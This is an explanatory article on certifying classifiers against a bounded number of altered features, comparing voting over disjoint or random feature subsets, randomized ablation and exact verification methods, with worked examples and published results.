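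Training against several types of alteration takes time in proportion to their number, so it is feasible for two or three types, and for every pair of the five valve sensors, but not for every choice of 8 pixels in a digit image. An attacker may also mix types. When Tramèr and Boneh combined partial rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images with partial ℓ∞ noise, accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one type. Similarly, an attacker who must choose between two protected sets can alter at most f features, but one who can combine them can alter up to 2f and may win the vote.

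### Learning about the attacker during training

Later theoretical work mostly gives the learner a way to find out what the attacker can do. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, the learner can submit a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either confirms that no permitted change fools the classifier or returns one that does. For a fixed but unknown T, each successful attack would show the learner some of the features it can't trust.

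A family of classifiers is learnable in this way exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any learner, even if some classifier in the family is always right and the learner sees the correct class after every guess. Even the family of rules "open if the flow exceeds c", for all real numbers c, fails this condition, because the opponent can keep choosing flows between the highest known to mean "closed" and the lowest known to mean "open". A perfect oracle also generally can't be run efficiently, and it can't help if the attacker picks T after the last query.

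In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume instead that the learner has a list of possible limits that includes the true one. If the limits are nested, like "at most one altered feature", "at most two" and so on, the learner can prepare for the largest limit consistent with its training data. This works without an oracle for any family with a finite VC dimension, a much weaker condition, which the flow rules satisfy. But some classifier in the family must be perfectly robust under the true limit. Otherwise, examples alone aren't enough even for nested limits, and Lechner and colleagues use the oracle again.

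Protected sets of equal size aren't nested, and for these it helps to let the classifier refuse to answer. Lechner and colleagues count a refusal as an error only on unaltered inputs. Their method trains a separate classifier for each possible protected set and answers only when all of them agree. With five sensors and at most two false readings, there are ten possible protected sets. One classifier was trained for the true set, so a unanimous answer is right whenever that classifier is. In the valve example, the ten classifiers need only three rules between them, the same f + 1 as in the table of key counts, because every set of three sensors contains sensor 1, 2 or 3.

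Another approach is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), the learner faces one set of permitted changes but only has to match how well the best classifier does against a larger set. For example, if the attacker can alter two features, the learner might only have to do as well as the best classifier does when the attacker can alter three.

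*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a learner that keeps learning while under attack. In each round it sees an altered input, predicts the class, and then finds out the original input and its true class. If the learner knows only that the permitted changes belong to a finite family, the upper bounds on its mistakes grow with the logarithm of the family's size. This growth is mild even for a huge family, since the binary logarithm of the number of ways to choose 8 pixels out of 784 is about 62. However, the bounds apply only to mistakes, not to the learner's memory, which runs out in the big-key task.

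## How can features be divided so that each one reaches few votes?

Engineers installed the five valve sensors as copies of each other. Most datasets don't list which features are copies, so a learning algorithm has to create its own redundancy. It can train a separate voter on each of several subsets of the features and take the majority vote. An altered feature reaches every voter that uses it. If f altered features together reach fewer than half of the voters, and all the other voters are right, the majority is right.

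Training classifiers on subsets of the features began as a way to improve accuracy. Ho, in *Random Decision Forests*, built many decision trees (classifiers that ask a series of questions about the features), each from a randomly selected part of the features, to raise accuracy on both the training data and new inputs. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, later tested whether this technique, by then known as the random subspace method, could make linear classifiers more robust to manipulated inputs, and found some hints that it could. Mesterharm and colleagues derived a guarantee from the method by counting the votes that an attacker can reach.

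### Four ways to choose the subsets

Mesterharm and colleagues analyse four designs in which every voter uses k of the n features. As an example, take n = 900 and k = 100, and suppose for now that a voter is always right unless one of its features has changed.

The simplest design splits the features into disjoint groups with one voter each, which gives n/k = 9 voters. Altering f features then affects at most f voters, or a fraction of at most fk/n. With four altered features, at most four of the nine voters are affected and the majority is still right. Five altered features can affect five voters and change the majority. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) proposes the same design with 2f + 1 groups and one decision tree for each group, so f altered features can affect at most f trees.

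The second design has one voter for every possible subset of k features. Suppose there are eight features and any two of them reveal the class. Splitting the features into four disjoint pairs gives four voters, and two altered features can reach two of them, which is enough for a tie. The second design uses all 28 possible pairs, and each feature belongs to seven. Two altered features reach 7 + 7 − 1 = 13 pairs, because one pair contains both, so the other 15 voters are still a majority.

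In general, a voter escapes if all its k features are among the n − f unaltered ones. That is true of C(n−f, k) of the C(n, k) voters, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The fraction reached is therefore

1 − C(n−f, k)/C(n, k).

For n = 900 and k = 100, five altered features reach 44.6% of the voters and six reach 50.8%. A vote over all subsets therefore withstands five altered features, one more than a vote over nine disjoint groups does. When n is much larger than k, the limit is about 0.69 · n/k altered features, compared with 0.5 · n/k for disjoint groups.

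A learner can't train all these voters, because there are about 10¹³⁵ of them in the example. The third design, the random subspace method itself, trains a random sample of them. If the attacker doesn't know the sample, the altered features reach the same fraction of voters on average as they would if every subset had a voter. But some features appear in more voters than others, and an attacker who knows which ones can alter those. With 500 random voters, five altered features reach 223 voters on average. By a rough calculation, the attacker's five best choices reach about 300, which is enough to win the vote.

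Mesterharm and colleagues therefore recommend other designs against a strong attacker. Engineers could instead calculate the worst case for the sample they drew, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this is NP-hard in general when subsets overlap, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Levine and Feizi's image classifier draws new random subsets of pixels for every prediction, so such an attacker has no fixed sample to study. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes the general method and lists its security uses, including certified protection against a limited number of altered features and defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules).

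The fourth design starts with one subset and repeatedly shifts it by one feature, returning to the first feature after the last. With ten features numbered 0 to 9 and the starting subset {0, 4, 8}, the next subsets are {1, 5, 9} and {2, 6, 0}. Over all ten subsets, each feature takes each of the three positions once, so it belongs to three subsets. In general, with n features and subsets of size k, each feature belongs to k of the n subsets, so f altered features reach at most a fraction fk/n of the votes. This is the same limit as for disjoint groups, but the number of voters no longer depends on k. The learner can also combine the shifts of several starting subsets without weakening the limit.

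If the starting subset has a regular pattern, the shifts repeat sooner. Starting with every ninth feature out of 900 gives only nine different subsets, and these are disjoint, so evenly spaced disjoint groups are a special case of cyclic shifts. For n = 900 and k = 100, the four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Voters | Voters reached by one altered feature | Altered features withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
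| Disjoint groups | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| All subsets | about 10¹³⁵ | one ninth of them | 5 |
| Random subsets | 500 (for example) | about 56 on average | depends on the sample |
| Cyclic shifts of one subset | up to 900 | one ninth of them | at least 4 |

In every design, the number of altered features that the majority vote can withstand is roughly proportional to n/k, so doubling that number requires giving each voter about half as many features.

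### Why no other choice of subsets does better

Mesterharm and colleagues prove that, for a given k, an attacker can always reach at least as large a fraction of the voters as when all subsets are used. In their proof, the attacker alters one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature used by the most voters not yet reached.

Suppose the attacker has altered i features so far and h voters are still untouched. Each of these voters uses at least k features, all of them among the n − i unaltered ones. On average, then, each unaltered feature belongs to at least hk/(n − i) untouched voters, so at least one feature belongs to that many. By altering it, the attacker leaves at most

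h · (1 − k/(n − i)) = h · (n − k − i)/(n − i)

voters untouched. Multiplying the factors (n − k − i)/(n − i) for i = 0, 1, …, f − 1 gives the largest fraction of voters that can escape. This product equals C(n−f, k)/C(n, k), which is exactly the fraction that escapes when the voters are all subsets of size k. In the example with eight features and two alterations, the factors are 6/8 and 5/7, and their product is 15/28.

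The theorem limits how many voters can avoid the altered features, but a classifier that uses the votes differently may tolerate more alterations. For example, the decoder for seven secret shares found the right class even though the attacker had reached 25 of the 35 groups. The theorem also does not determine which k to use, which depends on how accurate voters are with so few features.

### A bound from ordinary test data

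Real voters make mistakes even without an attack, so Mesterharm and colleagues run the trained voters on unaltered test inputs. They calculate each input's margin, which is the number of votes for the correct class minus the number for the wrong class with the most votes.

Let c be the largest number of voters that f altered features can reach. As with the vote gap, each of these voters can lower the margin by at most 2. Mesterharm and colleagues therefore count an input as an error whenever

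margin − 2c ≤ 0.

For example, if 25 voters use disjoint groups of features to choose between two classes, and the attacker can alter five features, then c = 5 and the margin has to be more than 10. An input with 18 correct votes and seven wrong ones has a margin of 11, so it is safe. An input with 17 correct votes and eight wrong ones has a margin of 9, so it counts as an error even though the vote is correct without an attack.

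The share of test inputs counted as errors estimates the worst-case error rate, but the true rate may be higher because the test inputs are only a sample. With N test inputs, the probability that the true error rate under attack exceeds the counted share by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). For 5,248 test inputs, adding a margin of 2.1 percentage points to the counted share gives an upper bound on the true rate with 99% confidence. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend using an exact binomial calculation in practice, which usually gives a smaller margin.

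The bound requires test inputs drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, but it doesn't require the voters to be independent of each other. Voters with redundant features tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, so a bound that multiplied their separate error rates would be far too optimistic. Counting the actual votes on each input avoids this problem, because inputs that many voters get wrong have a low or negative margin.

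The bound also holds if the attacker picks different features for each input, since c is the worst case for any choice. It assumes that every voter the attacker reaches votes in the most damaging way, which is realistic for a linear voter whose features have no upper or lower limit. A voter made of decision trees will often give the same answer after a single change, so the true error rate for such voters may be well below the bound.

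### Results on eight datasets

For one task, Mesterharm and colleagues used 409 features to classify characters in the Arial font as italic or not. They split the features among 25 voters. The error rate on unaltered test inputs was about 6%, and the worst-case count for five altered features was about 10%. So on roughly 90% of the inputs, at least 18 of the 25 voters were right, even though each saw only 16 or 17 features. Adding the 2.1-point allowance to the worst-case count gives a bound of about 12%.

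Assuming that every input is attacked is often too pessimistic. If five features go wrong in only one input out of ten, the expected error rate before the allowance is at most about 0.9 · 6% + 0.1 · 10% = 6.4%. Mesterharm and colleagues mention this kind of averaging for cases where the number of altered features varies.

Three of the other datasets came from a project that aims to detect unauthorised code on a device from its electromagnetic emissions. The devices were an Arduino board, a Raspberry Pi computer and a smart meter, and the features were energy levels at 512 or 1,024 frequencies. These features are redundant because the same information tends to appear at several related frequencies. Background noise may corrupt different frequencies at different times and places. The remaining four were public datasets about network attacks, the floor a person is on, marital status and types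 of forest.

Mesterharm and colleagues compared two ways of dividing features among voters, disjoint groups and random subsets, with an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees and had access to all the features. Each voter was also a random forest. For disjoint groups they reported the best result among nine settings with 3 to 31 voters, and for random subsets they used 500 voters.

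They tested these classifiers against a deliberately weak simulated attacker. For each input, it chose up to 35 features at random, favouring those most closely related to the class, and moved each to the end of its range on the other side of its average. For example, if a feature ranged from −2 to 3 with an average of 1, a value of −1 became 3. Because this attacker never examined the classifier, the results are better evidence of robustness to faulty equipment than to a determined opponent.

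On the Arduino data, the ordinary forest eventually got nearly half its predictions wrong, while both subset designs did much better. On the Raspberry Pi data, the ordinary forest was slightly better at first, but its accuracy fell quickly once the attacker altered more than ten features. The subset designs also held up well on the smart meter and font data. On the network-attack task, they tolerated roughly twice as many altered features as the ordinary forest before making many errors, even though each voter had only about six features.

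The method helped less on the two datasets with the fewest features. For marital status (68 features), Mesterharm and colleagues used only three groups, because the error rate on unaltered inputs rose quickly with more groups. Without an attack, the subset designs were less accurate than the ordinary forest, but they became more accurate as soon as the attack began. For forest types (54 features), the subset designs helped when one or two features were altered, but with more than two, every method did worse than always naming the most common class. On the remaining task, finding the floor from Wi-Fi signals, the attacker had little effect on any of the classifiers, and Mesterharm and colleagues weren't sure why.

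Random subsets generally did better than disjoint groups in these tests. This fits the theory, since the attacker didn't know which features the voters shared, but the random subsets also had 500 voters, while the disjoint groups had at most 31. The published worst-case bounds for random subsets don't show which method is better either. They are averages over all the samples that the learner might have drawn, so they don't limit what an attacker could do to the 500 voters actually drawn.

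The worst-case bounds on the emissions data were much weaker than the results against the simulated attacker. This is unsurprising, because even 31 perfect voters with disjoint feature groups are guaranteed a correct majority only when at most 15 features are altered, and the simulated attacks altered up to 35.

### How many groups?

Adding voters puts a smaller fraction of the votes within the attacker's reach, but it also leaves each voter with fewer features. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the effect on house prices in Ames, Iowa, using 352 features in disjoint random groups. The voters predicted a price instead of a class, so the median of their predictions replaced the majority vote. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 15% of the true price. The table gives the certified accuracy for different numbers of altered features:

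| Voters | None altered | 1 altered | 2 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 72.0% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 78.5% | 71.0% | 58.7% | 41.0% | 5.1% |
| 21 | 65.5% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 50.2% | 32.4% |
| 51 | 47.1% | 44.4% | 42.0% | 39.3% | 35.5% |

The best number of voters depends on how many features the engineers expect an attacker to alter. Five voters are best for one altered feature, 11 for two and 21 for three. With 51 voters, accuracy falls slowly as more features are altered, but it starts low. Always predicting the median price from the training data is correct 31.4% of the time, and an attacker cannot change that prediction by altering an input.

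Engineers rarely know f in advance. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest comparing several values of k on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and calculating the worst-case bound for each. They found that there is usually a point beyond which giving voters more features adds too little accuracy to make up for the extra votes an attacker can reach.

### Which features belong together?

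For disjoint groups of a given size, how one assigns the features affects the accuracy of the voters but not the limit fk/n. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared several ways to divide the pixels of an image, training a small neural network on each group with all the other pixels set to 0.

Square patches did much worse than random groups of pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a voter with one patch gets many near-copies of the same feature and nothing from the rest of the picture. A patch near the edge may not include any of the main object.

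Giving each voter evenly spaced pixels generally worked best. With 25 voters, the first gets pixels 1, 26, 51 and so on, the second gets pixels 2, 27, 52, and each gets a coarse version of the whole image. Compared with random groups, even spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 points on MNIST, both with 25 voters. The gain was at most 5.8 points with 115 voters on CIFAR-10, where each voter has only about nine pixels and regular spacing matters less. In one MNIST test with 80 voters and one altered pixel, random groups did better, at 72.2% against 68.0%.

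Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried overlapping groups, based on cyclic shifts of a random pattern. In the largest CIFAR-10 version, 1,000 voters had about 41 pixels each, as many as with 25 disjoint groups. Each pixel reached 40 of the 1,000 voters, which is the same 4% as one voter in 25. The certified accuracies were:

| Altered pixels | Random disjoint groups | Overlapping groups | Evenly spaced groups |
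|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| 12 | 14.2% | 12.7% | 25.0% |

With 25 disjoint voters, a guarantee for 12 altered pixels requires a unanimous vote. All 25 voters were therefore right on a quarter of the images when each voter's pixels were evenly spaced, but on only a seventh when they were chosen at random.

Overlapping groups helped less than the theorem about all subsets might suggest. In this test, they beat random disjoint groups by at most 3.5 points, required 40 times as many voters, and did worse for 12 altered pixels. This is partly because the proof adds up the damage from each altered pixel separately, so it counts a voter twice if two altered pixels reach it. But such a voter has only one vote to lose, which is the advantage of overlapping subsets. On MNIST, overlapping groups did beat evenly spaced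 ones when few pixels were altered, for example by 87.6% to 86.5% for four pixels with the same number of pixels per voter.

Even spacing has no consistent advantage for tables, where the order of the columns usually means little. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on weather records with 128 features, using them to predict the temperature to within 3°C. With 11 voters, evenly spaced columns did better than random groups, but they did worse with 21 and about the same with 31.

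When one column in a table depends on another, this can affect how many votes a false value reaches. Mesterharm and colleagues advise putting features that are functions of one another in the same group. For example, a false income reaches two votes if a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio belong to different voters, but only one if they belong to the same voter.

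## How is a guarantee computed for a single prediction?

Mesterharm and colleagues bound how often a voting classifier will be wrong across many attacked inputs, but an engineer about to act on one prediction needs a certificate for that prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, computes one from the votes of m voters that use disjoint groups of features.

### Half the vote gap

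Suppose nine voters give six votes to class A, two to B and one to C. The vote gap between A and B is four, so changing two votes from A to B would produce a tie.

Hammoudeh and Lowd number the classes and give every tie to the class with the lower number. Their formula includes this rule:

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if the winner does. If A wins ties, the certificate is 4/2 = 2. If B wins ties, it is 3/2 rounded down, or 1. Class C matters less here, because an attacker would need three altered votes to put it ahead.

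No larger number would be safe if an attacker could make each reached voter choose any class.

The engineers see only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certificate for that input is 2 and the attacker altered at most two features, the original input would have received the same prediction, because restoring it means changing at most two features.

### A second round of voting

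The formula does not use the voter that chose C. But that voter computed a score for every class before choosing the highest, so its scores also rank A against B. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this information in a run-off, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues had introduced to defend against poisoned training data. In the first round, the voters vote as before. In the second, each voter picks whichever of the two leading classes it scored higher.

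Suppose B wins ties against A, so the ordinary vote certifies only one altered feature. Suppose also that the voter for C scored A above B. A then wins the second round seven votes to two. Two altered votes would reduce this to five to four, and A would still win.

Certifying the run-off requires checking how many altered votes B or C would need to beat A in the second round. B would need three. C would first need one altered vote to overtake B and reach the second round, and would then have to beat A. If both voters for B scored A above C, A leads C by eight votes to one, so C would need four altered votes to win. C has to overtake B and beat A, so the larger number counts. In this example, A can therefore withstand two altered votes against B and three against C.

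A could also drop out in the first round, if two other classes both overtook it. A vote moved from A to B cuts A's lead over B by 2 and its lead over C by 1. Let g and h be A's leads over two rivals, each reduced by 1 if that rival wins ties. The number of altered votes A can withstand is then

d(g, h) = 1 + min{d(g − 2, h − 1), d(g − 1, h − 2)},

and d(g, h) = 0 once neither lead is above 1, except that d(1, 1) = 1. With the leads of 3 and 5 in this example, the answer is three. (The paper's appendix prints the stopping condition with a minimum where the main text has a maximum. That version would give 1 here, which is needlessly low.)

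The certificate is the smallest of these numbers, 2, which is one more than the ordinary vote gives. The run-off can also do worse than the ordinary vote. If A wins ties and the voter for C scored B above A, the ordinary vote certifies two altered features, but the run-off certifies only one because A's lead in the second round is six votes to three.

The run-off helped overall in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, raising the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST without any retraining. With only two classes, both rounds are the same, so the run-off changes nothing.

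### Altered training data

If an attacker falsifies a sensor's column throughout the training data, the voter that uses the column may learn anything, but the other voters don't use it. The certificate already accounts for the worst possible answer from the affected voter, so it holds whether the attacker altered that voter's training data, its input or both.

The certificate therefore covers all features altered in the training data, the input or both, and a feature altered in both counts once. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of predictions for 25 altered pixels. The guarantee holds even if an attacker changes those 25 pixels in all 50,000 training images, a total of 1.25 million pixels. On weather records, they certified 35.1% of predictions for seven features altered across more than three million training examples.

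This argument holds only if training is repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same voter. Otherwise, retraining could change votes in groups that the attacker never touched. The engineers also can't mix columns before dividing them into groups, for example by replacing the features with weighted sums of all of them.

The class labels must be genuine too, because every voter learns from all of them and one false label could affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a variant that gives each example's label to only one voter, while the others can still use the example's features. A false label then affects at most one vote and counts like an altered feature. However, each voter learns from far fewer labels, which may make it less accurate.

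### When groups share features

When groups overlap, finding the best certificate is NP-hard. It requires finding the smallest number of features that together reach enough voters to change the result. This task includes partial set cover, an NP-hard problem where the goal is to pick as few sets as possible that together contain a required number of items.

A weaker certificate is easy to compute. Suppose a feature reaches q voters, of which a currently vote for the winner and b for a particular rival. Altering the feature can shrink the winner's lead over that rival by at most q + a − b, because moving a vote to the rival shrinks the lead by two if the vote came from the winner and by one if it came from a third class, while votes the rival already has add nothing. These numbers are then added, largest first, until the total exceeds the lead. The calculation must be repeated for every rival,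 since the runner-up may not be the easiest one to put ahead.

Adding the numbers counts some voters more than once. Take the earlier example with eight features and one voter for each of the 28 pairs, and suppose all 28 vote for A. Each feature reaches seven voters and can shrink the lead by 14, so this method calculates that two features can remove the lead of 28. If B wins ties, it certifies only one altered feature. But any two features share one voter, so together they reach only 13. That leaves A ahead by 15 to 13, and the best certificate is 2. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an integer linear program, which searches for the exact optimum, could close such gaps but may take much longer.

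### One network and many random subsets

Levine and Feizi use a method they call randomized ablation, which classifies an image by a vote over random subsets of its pixels. Every vote comes from the same network, which they train to classify images from k randomly chosen pixels.

Levine and Feizi store each brightness s as a pair (s, 1 − s) so that the network can distinguish hidden pixels from black ones. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and hidden pixels are set to (0, 0). A method developed at the same time by Lee and colleagues instead replaces some pixels with random values, so the input doesn't show which pixels are original. The median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels with this method and 8 with hidden pixels.

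The certificate follows from a short calculation. Let p_A(x) be the probability that the network answers A when it sees k random pixels of x. If an attacker alters f of the n pixels, the probability that a random subset contains at least one of them equals the fraction of voters reached in a vote over all subsets:

β = 1 − C(n−f, k)/C(n, k).

When the subset contains no altered pixels, the network receives the same input from x and the altered image x′, so it gives the same answer. The answers can differ only on subsets that contain an altered pixel, which have total probability β. So each class's probability for x′ is within β of its probability for x.

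Class A keeps its majority if

p_A(x) − β > 1/2.

Class A also remains the most common answer if p_A(x) − β > p_B(x) + β for every other class B. This is equivalent to the vote-gap rule, since A's lead must exceed 2β. This second condition sometimes certifies predictions that the first does not. For example, if A has 70% of the answers, no other class has more than 10%, and β is 25%, the first condition fails because 70% − 25% = 45%, which is less than half. The second condition holds because 45% is more than 10% + 25% = 35%.

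For MNIST, Levine and Feizi got their best results with k = 45 of the 784 pixels. With eight altered pixels, β is about 37.8%, so the network must be right on more than 87.8% of the subsets. With nine, the requirement rises to 91.4%. With 12, β exceeds one half, so even a network that is right on every subset can't get a certificate.

A larger k makes the network more accurate but makes each subset more likely to contain an altered pixel. On MNIST, raising k from 45 to 100 increased clean accuracy from 96.7% to 98.8% but lowered the median certificate from 8 pixels to 4. On ImageNet, with k = 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, the median certificate was 16 pixels and clean accuracy was 61.0%, about 15 points below that of an ordinary network of the same design.

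### What is random about the guarantee

The limit β is exact, but p_A has to be estimated because there are too many subsets of 45 pixels to run the network on all of them. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random subsets to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability with 95% confidence. For instance, if the network outputs A for 9,000 of the 10,000 subsets, the bound is about 89.5%, which is enough to certify eight altered pixels on MNIST but not nine.

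A certificate can be wrong if the sampled subsets happened to be too favourable. Sampling more subsets reduces this risk. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 subsets and required 99.9% confidence, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

The certificate also applies to the answer that the network would give most often over all subsets. In use, the classifier has to estimate that answer from a new sample, which adds another small chance of error. It may also give no answer when the leading classes are too close, as happened for 0.45% of the unaltered MNIST images. Counting the votes of a fixed set of voters, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, avoids both sources of error.

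Jia and colleagues improved the analysis of randomized ablation in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the new calculation is tight for the most likely class and always certifies at least as much as the original. In their tests, it raised the median guarantee from 7 to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 10 on MNIST. The new calculation can also certify that a class stays among the few most likely, which is useful when the classifier returns a short list.

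### Predicting a number

In the house-price test described earlier, the median prediction took the place of the majority vote. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, so that a prediction from $170,000 to $230,000 counts as correct. Nine voters predict, in thousands of dollars:

160, 178, 185, 195, 201, 207, 215, 226, 240.

The median is 201. To push it above 230, an attacker needs at least five predictions above 230. One already is, so the attacker has to alter four others. Pushing the median below 170 also takes four altered predictions, so the certificate is 3.

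Each limit turns the predictions into a vote between two classes. For the question "is the price above $230,000?", eight predictions count as no and one as yes. The vote gap is 7, and half of that, rounded down, gives a result of 3 for this limit. Since the median has to stay within both limits, the certificate is the smaller of the two results.

Outside a test, the engineers don't know the true price. They can still use the same calculation, with limits around the classifier's own prediction, to find out how many altered features it takes to move that prediction by more than 15%.

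### Disjoint groups compared with random subsets

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared feature partition aggregation with randomized ablation on the two image datasets and tables of weather records and house prices. They measured the median certificate over all test inputs, counting a wrong prediction as worse than any certificate. A median of 13 pixels therefore means the classifier was right, and certified for at least 13 altered pixels, on at least half of the images.

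The table gives each method's best median and its clean accuracy at the same setting. The results for disjoint groups use the run-off on images, and those for random subsets use the improved analysis by Jia and colleagues. The last column shows the clean accuracy of disjoint groups when their median is only as high as the best median for random subsets.

| Dataset | Disjoint groups: median | Clean accuracy | Random subsets: median | Clean accuracy | Disjoint groups at the lower median |
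|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 4 features | 76.1% | 1 feature | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames house prices | 3 features | 65.5% | 1 feature | 67.2% | 84.6% |

At equal medians, disjoint groups were more accurate on all four datasets, by 3 to 17 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, both methods are much less accurate than the ordinary network that Levine and Feizi started from, which was right on 93.0% of unaltered images.

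The two methods used different kinds of model. For tables, the disjoint groups used boosted decision trees, which usually do well on such data. Randomized ablation can't easily use trees because it has to hide features, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave it linear models. This restriction explains part of its disadvantage on tables, but not all of it, since disjoint groups still did better when their voters were linear too.

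A median also describes only one point in a distribution. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), which compares another certified classifier with randomized ablation, recommends looking at certified accuracy for every number of altered features. Levine and Feizi's median of 16 pixels on ImageNet, for example, includes the many images that the classifier got wrong. Among the images it certified for the correct class, the median was 33.

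The difference in speed is much larger. To certify one prediction, the improved randomized ablation runs its network on 100,000 subsets, while disjoint groups need one run per voter. On CIFAR-10, certifying a prediction took 5.4 seconds with random subsets and 7 milliseconds with 115 voters. On the weather data, it took 0.31 seconds with random subsets and 0.1 milliseconds with disjoint groups.

Disjoint groups, with 115 voters on CIFAR-10 or 60 on MNIST, took about ten times as long to train on one computer as randomized ablation, which trains only one network. Several computers could share the work, however. On tabular data, disjoint groups trained 18 to 60 times faster than randomized ablation because they used decision trees, which are quick to train.

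### Proofs for an ordinary network

Both methods require a classifier that never processes all the features at once. More recent work tries to prove that a single network that takes the whole image as input is robust to a few altered pixels.

The basic step resembles the analysis of a linear classifier. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give an example with three features between −1 and 1 and the score

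2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃.

For the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), the score is 3.95. Altering the first feature can lower it by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. An attacker who can alter two features will choose the second and third, so the lowest possible score is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. If the attacker could alter all three, the lowest score would be −12.

In general, one subtracts the f largest possible decreases. The permitted set isn't convex, but this causes no error, because a linear score always reaches its minimum over the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing all permitted inputs) at a permitted input.

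Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this convex hull exactly. It is the part of a stretched ℓ1 ball that lies within the allowed range of every feature. With many features, the full ball has almost the same volume, but it includes points where one feature moves up to f times as far as allowed. Using the full ball in the example would give a lowest score of 3.95 − 2 · 11.55 = −19.15, which is worse than the lowest score when all three features can change.

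A neural network contains many non-linear steps, so the proof replaces each one with linear upper and lower bounds. The resulting errors accumulate from layer to layer and often become too large for the proof to succeed. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this method on the first 100 images for each of eight networks, with one pixel altered. On a fully connected MNIST network (where each unit receives every output of the previous layer), it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that an exact method had shown to be robust. On each of four convolutional MNIST networks, it did so for between 0 and 57 of the 93 to 95 robust images. On the Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, it proved robustness for none.

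Exact methods therefore divide the problem into smaller ones. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784, but a single proof that allows changes to any five pixels within a set of 200 covers 2.5 billion of them. The program CoVerD chooses sets that together cover every possible attack, and splits any set for which the proof fails into smaller ones. Adding the new bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests, where it had up to five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

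*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to divide the problem. Its program can try to prove in one step that no attack altering pixel 1 and any four others works, which covers about 16 billion choices of pixels. If this proof succeeds for each of the 784 pixels, no attack on five pixels can work. If it fails for pixel 1, the program tries pixels 1 and 2 with any three others, then pixels 1 and 3, and so on. If all five pixels are fixed and the bound still isn't good enough, an exact solver either completes the proof or finds an attack.

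Before each verification, the program tests a sample of such smaller problems to estimate which starting point will be fastest. The program would settle every case if it had unlimited time and an exact solver.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, first removing images that the network misclassified or that known attacks could break. With a limit of 30 minutes per image (an hour for the largest network), the results were:

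| Altered pixels | Images to verify | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% |

For five altered pixels, the improved CoVerD proved robustness for 375 of the 740 images and FocusBranch for 641. Part of this gain comes from processing many smaller problems at once on the graphics processors, which the improved CoVerD can't do.

These proofs are still limited to small networks and few pixels. Deng and colleagues tested only one CIFAR-10 network, which had fewer than 5,000 units, on ten images with three altered pixels. Five images remained after the first check, and the program proved four of them. On the largest MNIST network, with about 35,000 units, successful proofs for three pixels averaged 13 minutes.

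For four altered pixels on MNIST, exact proofs and voting guarantee similar shares of images. FocusBranch proved up to 87 of 100 images robust for a single network, and Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 86.5% of test images with 25 voters and evenly spaced pixels. Voting does better when more pixels are altered. Hammoudeh and Lowd's 25 voters certified 66.4% of images for eight altered pixels, while FocusBranch proved at most 55 of 100 robust for six. The two tests used different images, so small differences between their results mean little.

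Closing this gap for six or more altered pixels would require changing the network or its training as well as improving the method of proof. On each of the nine MNIST networks tested with six altered pixels, known attacks had already succeeded on at least 31 of the 100 images, so no method could have proved more than 69 robust.

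## What happens when the copies are noisy, dependent or missing?

The majority theorem requires every copy to reveal the class on every unaltered input. Trained voters rarely classify all of those inputs correctly, and they often make mistakes on the same ones. In some tasks, only the whole input reveals the class.

### Voters that are right 70% of the time

Suppose m voters with separate features choose between two classes. On an unaltered input, each votes correctly with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. Let S be the number of correct votes before the attack. The mean of S is m(1/2 + γ).

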